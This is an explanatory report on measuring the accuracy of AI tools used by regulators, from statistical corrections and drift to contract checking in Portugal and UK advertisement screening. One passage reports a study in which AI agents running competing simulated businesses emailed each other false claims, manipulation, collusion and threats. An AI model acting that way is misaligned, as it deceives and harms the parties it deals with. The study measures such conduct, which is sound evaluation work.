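An AI tool may still miss real problems even if a regulator checks 300 unflagged items and finds none. If 1% of unflagged items contained a real problem, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a miss rate of 1% is just compatible with the clean result at 95% confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ n when a sample of n items contains no errors. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

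A limit of 1% allows for up to 10,000 missed problems among a million unflagged items. If the tool had correctly flagged another 10,000 in the same batch, its recall could be as low as 50%, even though the sample contained no misses. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require checking 3,000 items and finding no misses, which is a lot of reading where breaches are rare, as they are among ordinary advertisements.

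### Correcting the share of flagged items

Regulators often want to know how common a problem is in the market as well as how well the tool works. The share of items flagged is a poor estimate of how common the problem is, because it includes false positives and leaves out misses. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same difficulty. Their correction uses the tool's recall, which doctors call sensitivity, and its specificity, the share of harmless items that it correctly leaves unflagged.

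The flagged items consist of real problems that the tool caught and harmless items that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented table, the tool flagged 10% of the 1,000 advertisements. Its sensitivity was 80% and its specificity was 890 ÷ 950, or 93.7%. The formula gives 0.037 ÷ 0.737, or 5%, which is the true share of advertisements that broke a rule.

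The correction works well when sensitivity and specificity are measured accurately. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) had only a small audit in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. They studied 2,583 emails that AI agents sent one another while running competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. Their system labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat.

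One of the researchers had labelled 50 emails by hand to check the language model that reads the text. The model agreed with 92% of these labels. Its specificity was 0.977, consistent with classifying 42 of 43 harmless emails correctly, but its sensitivity was only 0.571, consistent with detecting 4 of 7 misaligned ones. Correcting for these error rates gives a share of 18.7%, with a 95% interval from 6.7% to 55.7%. The true rate could be about half the measured rate or more than four times as high.

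The interval is wide because sensitivity was estimated from only seven emails. The model caught four of them. If it had caught five, the corrected share would be 14.8%, and if it had caught three, 25.3%. The number of real problems in an audit limits how precisely it can measure sensitivity, and a random sample of 50 items will usually contain few. The formula can also return a negative share if false positives are a little more common in the audit than in the full data.

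The correction also assumes that the audit tested the same system that produced the flags. This was only partly true here, because a separate program added some labels after comparing factual claims in the emails with the simulation's records. Li and colleagues therefore keep 12.6% as their main result and treat 18.7% as a correction for the text-reading step alone.

### An audit of police logs

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) shows what a larger audit can achieve. The study analysed 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force to find out how often incidents involved mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. The logs are short, hurried notes full of abbreviations, like some complaints. The researchers split the longer logs into segments, giving 3,850 in total, and had a language model read each segment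 five times for each indicator. They sorted the results into "no evidence", "uncertain" and "strong evidence".

One reviewer checked 250 segments. To cover every kind of label, the researchers included 40 segments with no evidence for any indicator, about 25 with strong evidence for each indicator, and the rest from the uncertain group. A program drew the segments at random within each group. The researchers call the review purposive, but its design is close to a stratified sample, so they could use it to correct the results for the whole set.

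The reviewer agreed with more than 96% of the "no evidence" labels for every indicator, from 126 of 131 for mental ill health to 171 of 171 for homelessness. The uncertain labels were much less accurate. For homelessness, the reviewer accepted 5 of 50, lowered 23, rejected 20 as irrelevant and raised 2. The model had treated stays in hotels and hospitals as signs of homelessness. For substance misuse, even the "strong evidence" label was correct in only 16 of 34 cases, partly because the model confused drugs with alcohol. The model mostly erred by being over-sensitive, though the reviewer also raised 21 labels for mental ill health.

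Raw agreement on homelessness across the whole review was 205 of 250, or 82%. That figure doesn't apply to the force's logs, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult segments. Weighting each label by how common it was among the incidents raises agreement to roughly 93%.

To correct the rates, Relins and Birks used the review to calculate how often each label was right, too strong or too weak, then relabelled the whole set in those proportions. They repeated this 10,000 times, drawing a new random sample from the 250 reviewed segments each time, to see how much the results varied.

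| Incidents with any evidence of | Model's labels | After correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The uncorrected figure for homelessness was more than three times too high.

The intervals are probably too narrow, at least for homelessness. The reviewer found no misses among the 171 "no evidence" segments, so none of the 10,000 repetitions could contain one. By the rule of three, a sample of 171 with no misses is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1.8%. If that rate applied to the 2,687 incidents labelled "no evidence", it would add as many as 47 incidents to a corrected total of 87. This estimate is rough because the 171 segments were not a random sample of their group. The reviewer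 also judged each segment against the model's label, which encourages agreement, and no second person repeated the work. Relins and Birks argue that another reviewer would probably have found the same pattern, because many of the errors were obvious and nearly all pointed the same way.

Control-room staff had already marked some incidents as involving mental ill health, drugs or alcohol. The researchers decided against using these marks as reference answers, though doing so would have taken less work. Of 34 incidents marked for drugs, the model found strong evidence in 7 and no evidence in 11. Some of the marked logs that the researchers read described only prank calls or dropped calls.

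Relins and Birks conclude that the corrected rates are defensible for a whole population, but that nobody should rely on a single label to make decisions about one incident. A correction can subtract 200 false positives from a total without identifying any of them.

### When an error rate goes out of date

Every figure so far describes one version of a tool, applied to one set of items under one set of rules. If any of these changes, the error rate may change too. This is called drift, and it has four common causes.

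Changing the model can change which documents are flagged, even when the total stays similar. Li and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other language models and identical instructions, and the share of emails labelled misaligned fell from 12.6% to 11.5% with one and 10.4% with the other. However, all three models flagged only 192 of the 428 emails that at least one of them flagged. If a supplier updated its model, a regulator might therefore see a stable number of flags and not notice that many now concerned different companies.

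Changing even one sentence of a prompt can have the same effect. Relins and Birks added clarifications to their prompts to stop particular mistakes, such as counting social drinking as a problem. They warn that these corrections suit one model and one set of logs, and that anyone using the prompts elsewhere should expect to test and revise them again.

A change in the law can make the reference answers wrong even though the tool works as before. Until May 2025, a Peruvian company could use a first call to ask for consent if it asked before mentioning a product. According to Indecopi's *Fiscalización spam telefónico* (2025), a set of slides for Peru's Congress, the amended code covers calls to consumers who have not consented on their own initiative. The phrase search would still flag the same calls, but reviewers could no longer use the old consent test to decide which ones broke the law.

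The inputs may also change. The same slides announce a second campaign, with more than a million calls from insurers, telecoms companies and banks. The filter for BBVA looked for phrases such as "tarjeta de crédito" (credit card) and "línea de crédito" (credit line). A search limited to those phrases would miss a seller who offered extra mobile data, so the 97.8% from the bank's calls may not hold for the new ones. Complaints that consumers write with the help of AI are another new kind of input.

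Staff usually check for changes in accuracy by running the tool on the same set of labelled items after every update. Because the items stay the same, any difference in the results comes from the tool. Staff should compare individual answers as well as total scores. In a hypothetical example, two versions could each get 450 of 500 items right, even though the new one corrected 30 old errors and made 30 new ones.

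The test set also has to be large enough. Li and colleagues ran three models on 2,583 emails, and the number of flags ranged from 268 to 325 depending on the model. On the 50 emails they used as a check, all three models gave identical answers about whether each email was misaligned, so a regulator with only that test set would have concluded that the models were interchangeable. Even a large fixed set contains no examples of next year's products or frauds, so the office also needs fresh random samples of current items.

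A control chart helps staff judge whether a change in those samples is more than chance. Walter Shewhart devised it in the 1920s to monitor factory production. Staff check a sample of the same size every week, plot the error rate, and draw a limit at three standard errors above the usual rate p:

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a tool usually mislabels 10% of complaints (an invented figure) and the weekly sample is 200, the limit is 10% + 6.4% = 16.4%. A week with 28 errors (14%) is within the normal range, but a week with 33 (16.5%) should be investigated. A slow rise in the error rate may never cross the limit, so many users also investigate after eight weeks in a row above the usual rate, which would happen by chance in only one of every 256 eight-week runs.

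The chart works poorly for rare errors. If the usual miss rate among unflagged items is 1%, the limit for a weekly sample of 200 is 3.1%, so the miss rate would have to triple before a typical week exceeded the limit. Combining several weeks into one sample makes the chart more sensitive but delays the warning. Staff can also plot the share of items that the tool flags, which requires no human labels. A sudden jump could mean that the market has changed rather than the tool. No consumer regulator appears to publish either kind of chart for its AI.

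### Records for reproducing an old output

When a company disputes a flag from two years ago, the regulator needs to show how the tool produced it. To do so, the regulator needs the original document or recording, the exact version of the model, the prompt or phrase list, the threshold and other settings, and the version of the coding rules in force at the time. To show how it estimated the error rate, it also needs the list of sampled items, the code that selected them and each reviewer's answer.

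Indecopi kept most of this and gave it to BBVA. The bank received the source code for the transcription, the list of sales phrases, the code for the random selection and the transcripts of all 1,155 calls. The file identified the software as Faster-Whisper 1.0.3 with the model large-v3-turbo. The disclosure gave the bank material for its objections, including the faulty transcripts. It also allowed Indecopi to point to an annex in response to the claim that it had never explained its random selection.

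Whisper is free to download, so an office can store a copy and run it again years later. A model that runs on a supplier's servers may become unavailable when the supplier retires it. Even a stored model may give different results for the same text, because many language models generate words partly at random. Relins and Birks used a setting that allows this variation, and the model's output sometimes reported strong evidence in a segment on one run and none on the next. A regulator should therefore save the output when it is produced, along with everything used to produce it.

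## Checking contracts against the rules

An error rate for a contract checker is harder to interpret than one for Indecopi's call filter, because a single contract goes through dozens of checks. Each check determines whether a required clause is present, whether its content meets the rule, or whether the contract contains a clause the law prohibits. A tool can be good at one of these and poor at another, so a single accuracy figure for "contract analysis" is hard to use.

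### Present, correct or prohibited

Consumers in the EU have 14 days to withdraw from a credit agreement, and the agreement has to tell them so. A tool can check whether a draft mentions this right, but a draft that gives the customer only 10 days would pass that check and still break the rule. The tool therefore also has to read the number and identify what it refers to.

A contract doesn't always contain all the information needed to check it. In 2024, Banco de Portugal inspectors examined personal and car loans at five lenders and found annual percentage rates that left out compulsory insurance or the cost of registering the car. They also found car finance classified as personal credit, which has a different maximum rate. A tool that read such a contract could find the rate, compare it with the wrong maximum and report no problem.

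Rules about numbers are much easier to check when lenders report the figures as data. Portuguese lenders send the central bank the basic terms of signed consumer credit agreements every month in a machine-readable format, so it can check them against the maximum rates without language processing. According to the Banco de Portugal's *Banking Conduct Supervision Report 2023* (2024), the bank checked 1,593,930 agreements this way and found signs of a breach in 2,079.

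Prohibited clauses are a different problem because lenders can word them in many ways. Portuguese lenders may not make a consumer loan conditional on opening or keeping a current account with them. The Banco de Portugal's *Banking Conduct Supervision Report 2021* (2022) describes a check of clauses from 147 drafts used by 97 institutions, after which the central bank ordered 81 of them to stop using such conditions. A search for "must open an account" would find the most explicit wording but miss this invented example: "Instalments are debited from the customer's account with the bank, which remains open until full repayment."

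That rule specifies the forbidden condition, but EU law also prohibits unfair terms in general, meaning those that create a significant imbalance against the consumer, contrary to good faith. Whether a fee or a right to change the contract is unfair can depend on the rest of the contract, and experts may disagree.

### Why absence is harder to verify

A technician can prove that a contract contains a clause by pointing to one passage, but has to read the whole contract, including the annexes and any price list it refers to, to prove that the clause is missing. In an invented example, if a draft has 150 clauses and each takes a minute to read, confirming that a highlighted clause is present takes one minute, while confirming that the draft has no such clause takes two and a half hours.

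A required clause may also be present but worded unexpectedly. CGAP lists this among the difficulties of the Portuguese pilot, because lenders' drafts follow no standard format and a lender can comply with the same rule in several ways. And if the software fails to read page 7, it will report the clauses on that page as missing, just as if the lender had left them out.

If the tool wrongly reports that a required clause is missing, a technician will usually discover the error, because the report prompts a search. Wrongly reporting that a clause is present is more dangerous, because nobody looks any further. For example, the tool might mistake a clause about early repayment for the right of withdrawal and mark the requirement as met.

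A tool's finding that a contract contains no prohibited clauses is harder to check than a flag. A reviewer can check a flag by reading the highlighted passage, but confirming that there are no prohibited clauses means reading the whole contract.

### The Banco de Portugal's contract tool

The Banco de Portugal's staff spend a combined 24 to 48 months each year reading draft contracts by hand, and about two-thirds of that time goes on comparing the drafts with the rules. The work requires legal expertise, but the analysts find it repetitive. The bank also hoped that faster analysis would let it act before a bad clause harmed customers.

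In 2019 the supervision department ran a three-month pilot, mainly to compare the software's assessments with those of its own analysts. The pilot covered one type of contract, personal loans, and 18 fairly simple requirements. According to CGAP, these are about 20% of all the requirements that staff check by hand, which implies a total of around 90. Staff consider fewer provisions in each analysis, about 60, perhaps because some requirements apply only to certain products.

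The 18 requirements came from a list the lawyers already kept. The supplier's platform, which ran on the bank's own servers, applied each requirement as an explicit rule to the text of every stored draft and showed the results on a dashboard. A rule for the right of withdrawal, for example, might look for words such as "withdraw", "revoke" or "cancel" near a number of days, then compare the number with 14.

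The rules took several rounds to write, and experts corrected the settings as results came in. Specialists also chose which requirements to automate and compared the tool's results with the analysts' own. For the full version, the bank planned to prioritize requirements that matter most to consumers, take staff the longest to check or give the most reliable results. Lawyers would keep checking the most complex requirements, which CGAP does not expect any tool to handle completely.

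According to CGAP, the pilot made the bank highly confident that such a tool would be reliable, at least for simple requirements. CGAP doesn't report the tool's accuracy or how many contracts were tested, so readers can't tell whether it was right 90% or 99% of the time. The results also don't cover the other 80% of the requirements, which include the difficult ones.

The time saved is also an estimate. The bank assumed that the full tool would automate half of the rules. Comparing drafts with rules takes two-thirds of the time, so automating half of that would save a third of the total, or 8 to 16 months a year. This assumes that the automated rules take as long to check by hand as the others, but easy rules probably take less time and are also the first that a tool can handle. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to check the tool's output.

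A different supplier began work on the full version in January 2021, with a first release due later that year. The plan was to expand coverage in stages to nearly all requirements and contract types. The bank intended to calibrate the tool against its lawyers' earlier analyses of the same drafts. Most of these analyses are in Excel files, and they are a fairly good reference set because the lawyers wrote them without seeing the tool's answers.

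The bank's later publications do not make clear what became of the full version. An undated notice on the bank's customer website says the bank "is developing" the tool and mentions a World Bank report from 2021. In 2023 the bank ordered five institutions to revise their draft car loan contracts, but the summary of that year's supervision report doesn't mention software. The consumer credit chapter of the report for 2024 has no section on draft contracts. In its annual report for the same year, the Banco de Portugal (2025) describes Alya, its general AI platform, as a first step in automating supervision.

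RTP's *BdP quer rever preçários dos bancos para facilitar comparação de ofertas* says the supervision report on 2025 includes clarifying "regras e minutas" (rules and draft contracts) among its areas of work. But an opinion article, CNN Portugal's *A IA já está a tomar decisões na banca* (2026), says the latest supervision report contains very little about AI and does not dwell on models or automation. The contract tool may be in daily use, absorbed into Alya, or abandoned. Its only published results are from a small pilot in 2019.

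### ARBUZ and CLAUDETTE

The Polish competition and consumer authority, UOKiK, built ARBUZ, a tool that deals only with prohibited clauses. It searches standard contracts for wording that may be abusive and marks it for UOKiK's staff, who make the legal assessment. Poland has unusually many examples of such clauses because UOKiK kept a public register of those a court had declared prohibited, which grew to several thousand entries.

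Like other past decisions, these entries aren't a representative sample, and they include no acceptable clauses. A developer has to get those from another source, and a model may then learn to distinguish the two sources rather than fair and unfair terms. UOKiK does not appear to have published precision or recall for ARBUZ, so outsiders can't tell how well it handles this problem.

In 2019 CLAUDETTE, an academic project based at the European University Institute in Florence, reported tests on the terms of service of 50 online platforms. Legal annotators had marked about 1,000 of the roughly 12,000 sentences as potentially or clearly unfair, in eight categories such as limits on liability and the right to change the terms without the customer's agreement. The best combination of classifiers reached a precision of about 83% and a recall of about 80% in detecting these sentences.

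These scores are useful for a research tool but less impressive when applied to a whole contract. Each contract has about 20 unfair sentences, and the system would miss about four of them and wrongly flag about three fair ones. CLAUDETTE's classifiers predate today's large language models, so their scores are a historical baseline rather than a guide to what a regulator could achieve now. No regulator appears to have published a comparable test of a language model from 2025 or 2026 on consumer contracts.

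The Portuguese tool can't be ranked even roughly against ARBUZ and CLAUDETTE, because it mostly checked loan agreements for required information, while the other two look for clauses that should not be there. CLAUDETTE's 80% recall, for example, can't be used to judge whether the Portuguese tool detects a missing right of withdrawal.

### From one clause to a whole contract

Suppose a tool checks 40 required items in each contract and judges each one correctly 98% of the time (an invented figure). If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 40 right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. It would make at least one error on more than half of the contracts, although its supplier could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. With the 18 items of the Portuguese pilot, the tool would check about 70% of contracts without error, and with 60 items, about 30%. To check 95% of contracts without error on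 40 items, it would have to judge each item correctly 99.87% of the time.

Errors are rarely independent. A bad scan can cause many wrong answers about one contract, and a badly written rule can produce the same wrong answer across many contracts. The average stays at 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 errors per contract however the errors are distributed, but the share of contracts with no errors can range from 20% to 98%. The table shows four invented cases, all with 98% of items judged correctly.

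| How the errors fall | Contracts with no error |
|---|---|
| One rule fails in 80% of contracts, and the other 39 always work | 20% |
| Errors are independent | 45% |
| In 10% of contracts, 11% of items are wrong, and in the rest, 1% | 60% |
| In 2% of contracts, every item is wrong | 98% |

Each case would need a different remedy. If one rule causes all the errors, staff can rewrite it in an afternoon. If all the errors fall in unreadable contracts, staff can send those to a technician and trust the rest. Independent errors are the hardest to handle, because nothing about a contract shows that it needs checking. To tell these cases apart, the regulator has to count errors for each requirement and each contract, as well as overall.

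Errors may also repeat across lenders. In its 2021 figures, the Banco de Portugal counted the members of the Crédito Agrícola group of mutual banks separately. If those banks use the same standard contract, one misread clause produces dozens of identical errors, and testing dozens of their contracts would provide little more evidence than testing one.

Scoring a tool by whole documents can also make it look better than it is. A common method treats a contract as correctly flagged if the tool finds any real problem in it. Suppose a contract contains three prohibited clauses, and the tool has an independent 80% chance of finding each. It will flag the contract 99% of the time but find all three clauses only 51% of the time. If the technician reads only the highlighted passages, the lender may be ordered to delete just one clause and could keep using the other two.

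Document-level scores become almost meaningless when nearly every document has a fault. Banks that sell structured deposits, whose return depends on something like share prices, must first send the Banco de Portugal a key information document. In 2024 the regulator checked 67 of these and requested corrections to 66. Software that flagged every document regardless of its contents would have had a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 100%, but it would not have identified which sentences to correct, which is what staff needed to know.

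### A test on 7,000 fields

A Portuguese funding programme provides a larger test of item-by-item checking by a language model. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking claims from householders who had installed solar panels, new windows and similar improvements. The programme received about 80,000 applications, with an average of eleven documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items for every application. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, read the documents and extracted details such as the amount on an invoice. The system then compared these details with what the applicant had entered, and marked the item "No Verification Needed" if they matched or "Manual Check" if they didn't.

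The task is simpler than judging whether a clause is unfair, but it resembles a contract check in which software looks for required information and compares it with a known value. The system took about 90 seconds and cost about €0.09 per application, and it processed all the applications in less than three weeks.

Marques and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 fields from 200 applications. On average, 76% of the fields needed no human intervention, and 88% of the outputs were accurate. Most of the errors were minor or easy to spot, such as spelling mistakes and false alerts. With 35 fields per application, a 12% error rate still means about four errors in each. If errors were independent, only about 1% of applications would have none.

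The 76% figure includes fields where the output was obviously wrong, for instance because of a misplaced digit. Somebody has to look at the output to notice such an error, so the figure isn't the share of fields that people can safely leave unread. It is also hard to reconcile with the 88%. If every correct output counts as needing no intervention, the share should be at least 88%. The gap may arise because the lower figure averages the sections of the form, while the higher one counts each field equally.

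The sample also spread the 200 applications evenly across the types of home improvement. In the programme, heating and cooling systems accounted for 48% of applications and water efficiency for 0.5%. The averages are therefore not estimates for the whole programme.

Marques and colleagues reverse the usual meanings of "false positive" and "false negative". They call a missed discrepancy a false positive and a false alarm a false negative, which makes sense if "positive" means that a field passes the check. Their "negligible false-positive rate" means that the system missed few real discrepancies. A regulator who read the phrase in the usual way would think that the system raised few false alarms, and might buy it for that reason. The researchers gave priority to reducing false alarms, because these create work for reviewers, but misses would usually matter more to a regulator worried about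 illegal clauses.

Reviewers' productivity rose by 20.1% after the system was introduced, much less than one might expect if three-quarters of the fields needed no intervention. Reviewers still had other work to do on each application, and some lost confidence in the tool after seeing errors. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which may mean that reviewers made fewer mistakes. But this was a before-and-after comparison in a programme already under way, so reviewers' growing experience may explain part of both changes. The Banco de Portugal's expected saving of a third of its staff time is also uncertain, because it is based on the share of rules the tool would automate.

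The same researchers built a second system to summarise companies' applications for help with expanding abroad. On 50 past applications that people had reviewed without AI, the model's summaries had an average similarity of 0.77 to the reviewers' own, on a scale where 1 means a near-perfect match. On 11 new applications, where reviewers had the tool, similarity rose to 0.99. Marques and colleagues interpret the rise as better alignment and more standardised reviews. But reviewers may equally have kept the AI's text with few changes, in which case the 0.99 can't be used to judge whether the summaries were right.

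### Quotations and altered contracts

A regulator can make a language model's answers easier to verify by requiring a quotation for each one. If a contract includes a right of withdrawal, for example, the model would have to return "present", the clause number and the exact words it relied on. A technician can then check the answer in seconds without searching the whole contract.

A simple program should first confirm that the quotation appears in the contract. It removes differences in spacing and line breaks, then searches the stored text for an exact match. If it finds none, the office rejects the answer and sends the item to a technician. This catches invented clauses without relying on another AI's judgement.

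Exact matching will reject some good answers because the model has corrected a spelling mistake or dropped a comma. Allowing small differences fixes this but creates a worse problem, since "may" and "may not" differ by one short word and "14 days" and "41 days" contain the same digits. The program can allow differences in punctuation, but it should require numbers and negative words to match exactly.

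A quotation that matches the extracted text can still support a wrong answer. The model may quote the sentence that grants a right and ignore the next one, which excludes loans the bank has already paid out. The extraction may also have misread the page, turning 5.9% into "59%". The technician should therefore see the quoted passage on the original page, with the text around it.

If the tool reports that a clause is missing, it has nothing to quote, so the office can ask it to return the closest passage and explain why that passage doesn't meet the requirement. A second search, section by section, may find a clause that the first missed. The system should also record whether it read every page, and use different codes for "not in the contract" and "could not read". In the funding study, one prompt told the model to return "None" for any missing value, and an unreadable value could easily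 be recorded as "None" too.

Tests with altered contracts measure these failures. Staff take a draft that lawyers have approved, delete the right of withdrawal and run the tool again. The correct answer is now "missing", so nobody has to label the contract again. Staff could also shorten the withdrawal period from 14 days to 10, insert a prohibited clause or add a sentence in an annex that cancels the right. Other changes should not affect the answer, such as rewording a clause without altering its meaning or replacing the lender's name. If the answer does change, the tool is reacting to something irrelevant.

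Staff could use 20 approved drafts with 40 required clauses each to produce 800 contracts that each lack one clause. They would have to remove every passage that states the requirement, since a contract that repeats the clause in its annex would still comply. The 800 results would be less informative than results from 800 separate contracts, because they come from only 20 originals. Deliberate deletions are also more clear-cut than the faults in real drafts, so a tool will probably do better on this test than in use.

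The Banco de Portugal has more realistic material in its archive. When it orders a lender to correct a clause, the lender writes a replacement draft, so the archive may hold two versions of the contract in the lender's own words, one with the illegal clause and one without it. A good tool should flag the first and pass the second on that point. The 81 orders of 2021 could supply up to 81 such pairs, although lenders that share a standard contract should count as one.

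## Screening advertisements

Portuguese lenders have to send their draft contracts to the central bank, but UK companies don't have to file their online advertisements with anyone. The ASA, the UK's self-regulatory body for advertising, therefore collects them itself. The industry funds the ASA through a levy, and an industry committee writes the advertising code, known as the CAP Code, which the ASA applies. The ASA publishes rulings, tells advertisers to change or withdraw advertisements, and asks platforms to remove the ones that stay up, but it can't impose fines.

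### Active Ad Monitoring

The ASA's in-house system, Active Ad Monitoring, captures advertisements from social media, search results and websites, using public sources, the ASA's own monitoring tools and proprietary datasets. AI models then pick out those that seem relevant to a topic or likely to break a particular rule, and the ASA's specialists review the results. According to the ASA's briefing note on the system, the specialists receive a weekly list that explains the possible problem in each advertisement, and they can also search the collection themselves.

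As with contracts, the hardest losses to notice are the items the system never captures. The ASA's *AI at work in advertising ad regulation* explains that when the ASA began monitoring cryptocurrency advertising, the system collected material from relevant advertisers and looked for problems in it. It would probably have missed advertisements from a seller that nobody at the ASA had heard of.

The system handled 28 million advertisements in 2024, ten times as many as in 2023. The ASA's *Annual Report 2025* gives a figure of nearly 60 million for 2025, while its website gives more than 60 million. The ASA expects about 80 million in 2026, according to *From AI Sweeps To Green Claims* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's account of a conversation with the ASA's chief executive.

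These totals count everything that passed through the system, but in most projects its first task is to discard irrelevant material, so AI didn't check all 60 million advertisements against the whole code. According to Mondaq's *ASA Pulse Report On Environmental Claims In Online Advertising*, the system screened 7.7 million advertisements for the ASA's study of environmental claims and found such claims in 61,000, or 0.8%. Far fewer advertisements lead to a case. Lewis Silkin's *What You Need To Know From The ASA's Latest Strategy* (2026) reports that the system scanned 40 million "ads and potential ads" in the first half of 2026, and that the ASA's data science work identified 168 cases for investigation, including 40 that ended in published rulings. That is about one case for every 238,000 advertisements scanned. This ratio can't be used to judge the AI, since it depends on how many advertisements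 break the rules and how many cases the staff have time to pursue.

### The alcohol trial

The ASA looks for one kind of problem in most of its projects, but in 2025 it tried checking advertisements against all of Section 18 of the code, which covers alcohol. Its October 2025 report describes the method and, unusually for a regulator, estimates both precision and recall.

The system collected nearly 6,000 paid advertisements that UK users saw during one month in early 2025. They promoted alcoholic drinks, alcohol-free alternatives, pubs, events and similar businesses. A large language model, which the ASA does not name, examined the text and images of each one. Its prompt contained the rules, examples from past rulings and further principles that ASA staff use for such cases. The model flagged the advertisements it rated more likely to break a rule and gave a reason for each. In a mock-up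 based on a real example, the model flagged the phrase "Gentle on the Waistline" as a claim about weight control, which the code prohibits for alcoholic drinks, and the technicians agreed.

Technicians who specialise in alcohol advertising reviewed every flag, and the ASA also tested a sample of unflagged advertisements to estimate what the model had missed. The ASA estimates precision at about 40% and recall at about 65%, which means the technicians rejected roughly six flags in ten and the model missed about a third of the advertisements with a possible problem.

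The ASA doesn't publish the number of flags or the size of the unflagged sample, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of the number of flags. It judged 96% of the alcohol advertisements very likely compliant, 2% very likely non-compliant and 2% borderline, each with a margin of error of one percentage point. If 4% of 6,000 advertisements had a possible problem, that makes 240 advertisements. With a recall of 65%, the model would have caught 156 of these and missed 84. With a precision of 40%, it would have raised 390 flags, of which the technicians would have rejected 234. Allowing for the margin of error, the number of flags was probably between 300 and 500. This calculation excludes the alcohol-free advertisements, which the ASA assessed separately without giving their number.

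The 40% is also a generous measure of precision, because it counts every flag that revealed a "possible" breach. The ASA reports 101 likely breaches in total. If there were 390 flags, about 26% of them revealed a likely breach, and the other confirmed flags concerned borderline cases. Even so, reading about 400 advertisements instead of 6,000 saves a lot of time, and the ASA considers the effort worthwhile.

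The ASA explains the rejected flags only in general terms, saying that the model lacks an expert's judgement and grasp of context and so flagged many advertisements that proved harmless on closer inspection. It gives no breakdown by rule, but says the model did very well on definite rules and struggled with those that need interpretation. The borderline cases seem to illustrate this difficulty. Many hinted that alcohol was essential to a good time or brought social or sexual success, and a model looking for links between alcohol and social success could find one in almost any picture of a party. One mock-up combines the phrase "The night of your life" with flying underwear and a cartoon animal. The model objected to all three, and the technicians thought the advertisement would probably need further investigation.

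By contrast, about 48% of advertisements for alcohol-free drinks had a potential problem, nearly always a missing or unclear statement of alcoholic strength. The code requires a prominent statement because some people need to avoid even 0.5% alcohol.

The ASA is exploring adding technicians' feedback and more of its published guidance to the prompts, giving more weight to advertisements that could do more harm or reach more people, linking advertisements from the same campaign, and trying newer models. Most of these changes should raise precision, but they may do less for recall, because the feedback comes mainly from flagged advertisements and shows where the model was too strict. To show where the model was too lenient, the ASA would have to feed back the breaches it missed in the unflagged sample, and there are probably few of those. Ranking by harm could even lower recall if minor breaches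 drop off the list.

### Five breaches in 140,000 advertisements

About 4% of the advertisements in the alcohol trial had a possible problem. The rate for airlines was far lower, which reduces precision (the share of flagged advertisements that are real problems). According to Marketing Beat's *How the ASA used AI to monitor 28 million online ads*, the ASA's system had identified many airlines whose online advertisements misleadingly suggested that flying was sustainable. The ASA ruled against several of these advertisements in 2023. When it followed up by monitoring about 140,000 advertisements, it found five that clearly broke the rules, or one in 28,000.

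The ASA doesn't say how many flags its technicians had to read to find those five. Suppose the AI caught all five and wrongly flagged 1% of the compliant advertisements. It would have raised about 1,400 false flags, and its precision would have been 5 ÷ 1,405, or 0.4%. In the reconstruction of the alcohol trial, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of compliant advertisements. At that rate, the airline check would have produced about 5,600 false flags.

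A system that wrongly flagged 1% would still be useful. At two minutes per advertisement (an invented figure), a technician would need 47 hours to read the 1,405 flagged advertisements, compared with more than 4,600 hours to read every advertisement.

Advertisements for weight-loss medicines have a higher base rate. UK law prohibits advertising prescription-only medicines to the public. The ASA's *Weight-loss prescription-only medicines* describes 12 months of monitoring, to January 2026, in which the system analysed more than 95,000 paid advertisements from 44 advertisers. About 35,000 concerned weight management. The ASA judged around 900 likely to break the rules, according to Lewis Silkin's *ASA Targets Oral GLP-1 Advertising In Latest Weight-loss Medicines Rulings* (2026). If all of these were among the 35,000, the base rate was 2.6%, about 700 times the rate for airlines. At that base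 rate, a tool with perfect recall that wrongly flagged 1% of compliant advertisements would have a precision of 73%.

Enforcement then lowers the share of advertisements in breach. By January 2026, 99% of the weight-loss advertisements complied with the ASA's notice to the industry. With 1% in breach, the precision of the same hypothetical tool falls to about 50%, so about half of its flags are false. The tool works as well as before, but there are fewer real breaches for it to flag.

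One way to reduce false flags is to filter in two stages, as the ASA does for environmental claims. If 1% of the airline advertisements contained such a claim (an assumption, close to the ASA's figure for all sectors), the first stage would keep about 1,400. A second check that wrongly flagged 1% of those would raise only 14 false flags alongside the five real breaches. But the first stage can discard real breaches, and with the 63% recall of the ASA's filter, it would lose about two of the five on average.

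Checking a random sample of unflagged advertisements helps little when breaches are this rare. If the AI had missed another five, staff would need to check about 45% of the unflagged advertisements, or some 62,000, to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Staff could instead spend an afternoon mixing in advertisements that the ASA has already ruled against, including reworded copies, and counting how many the system flags. This would measure recall only for known kinds of breach.

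### On the face of the advertisement

Some breaches are visible in the advertisement itself, such as a beer advertisement that doesn't state the alcoholic strength or a cryptocurrency advertisement that doesn't carry the required risk warning. The AI can still get these wrong, for instance by failing to read small print or by misinterpreting "20% off". But a technician can check the AI's answer by looking at the advertisement, and two technicians will usually agree, so error rates are easy to measure.

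A list of banned words catches only some of the advertisements that promote prescription-only medicines. The rulings that Lewis Silkin describes include advertisements by MedExpress and Juniper that promoted these medicines without naming any. The ASA had previously objected to the phrase "Obesity Treatment Jab" because consumers would understand it to mean an injectable medicine. A search for brand names would miss all of these. A language model can recognise an implied reference to a medicine, but it may also flag a lawful advertisement for a diet plan or a consultation.

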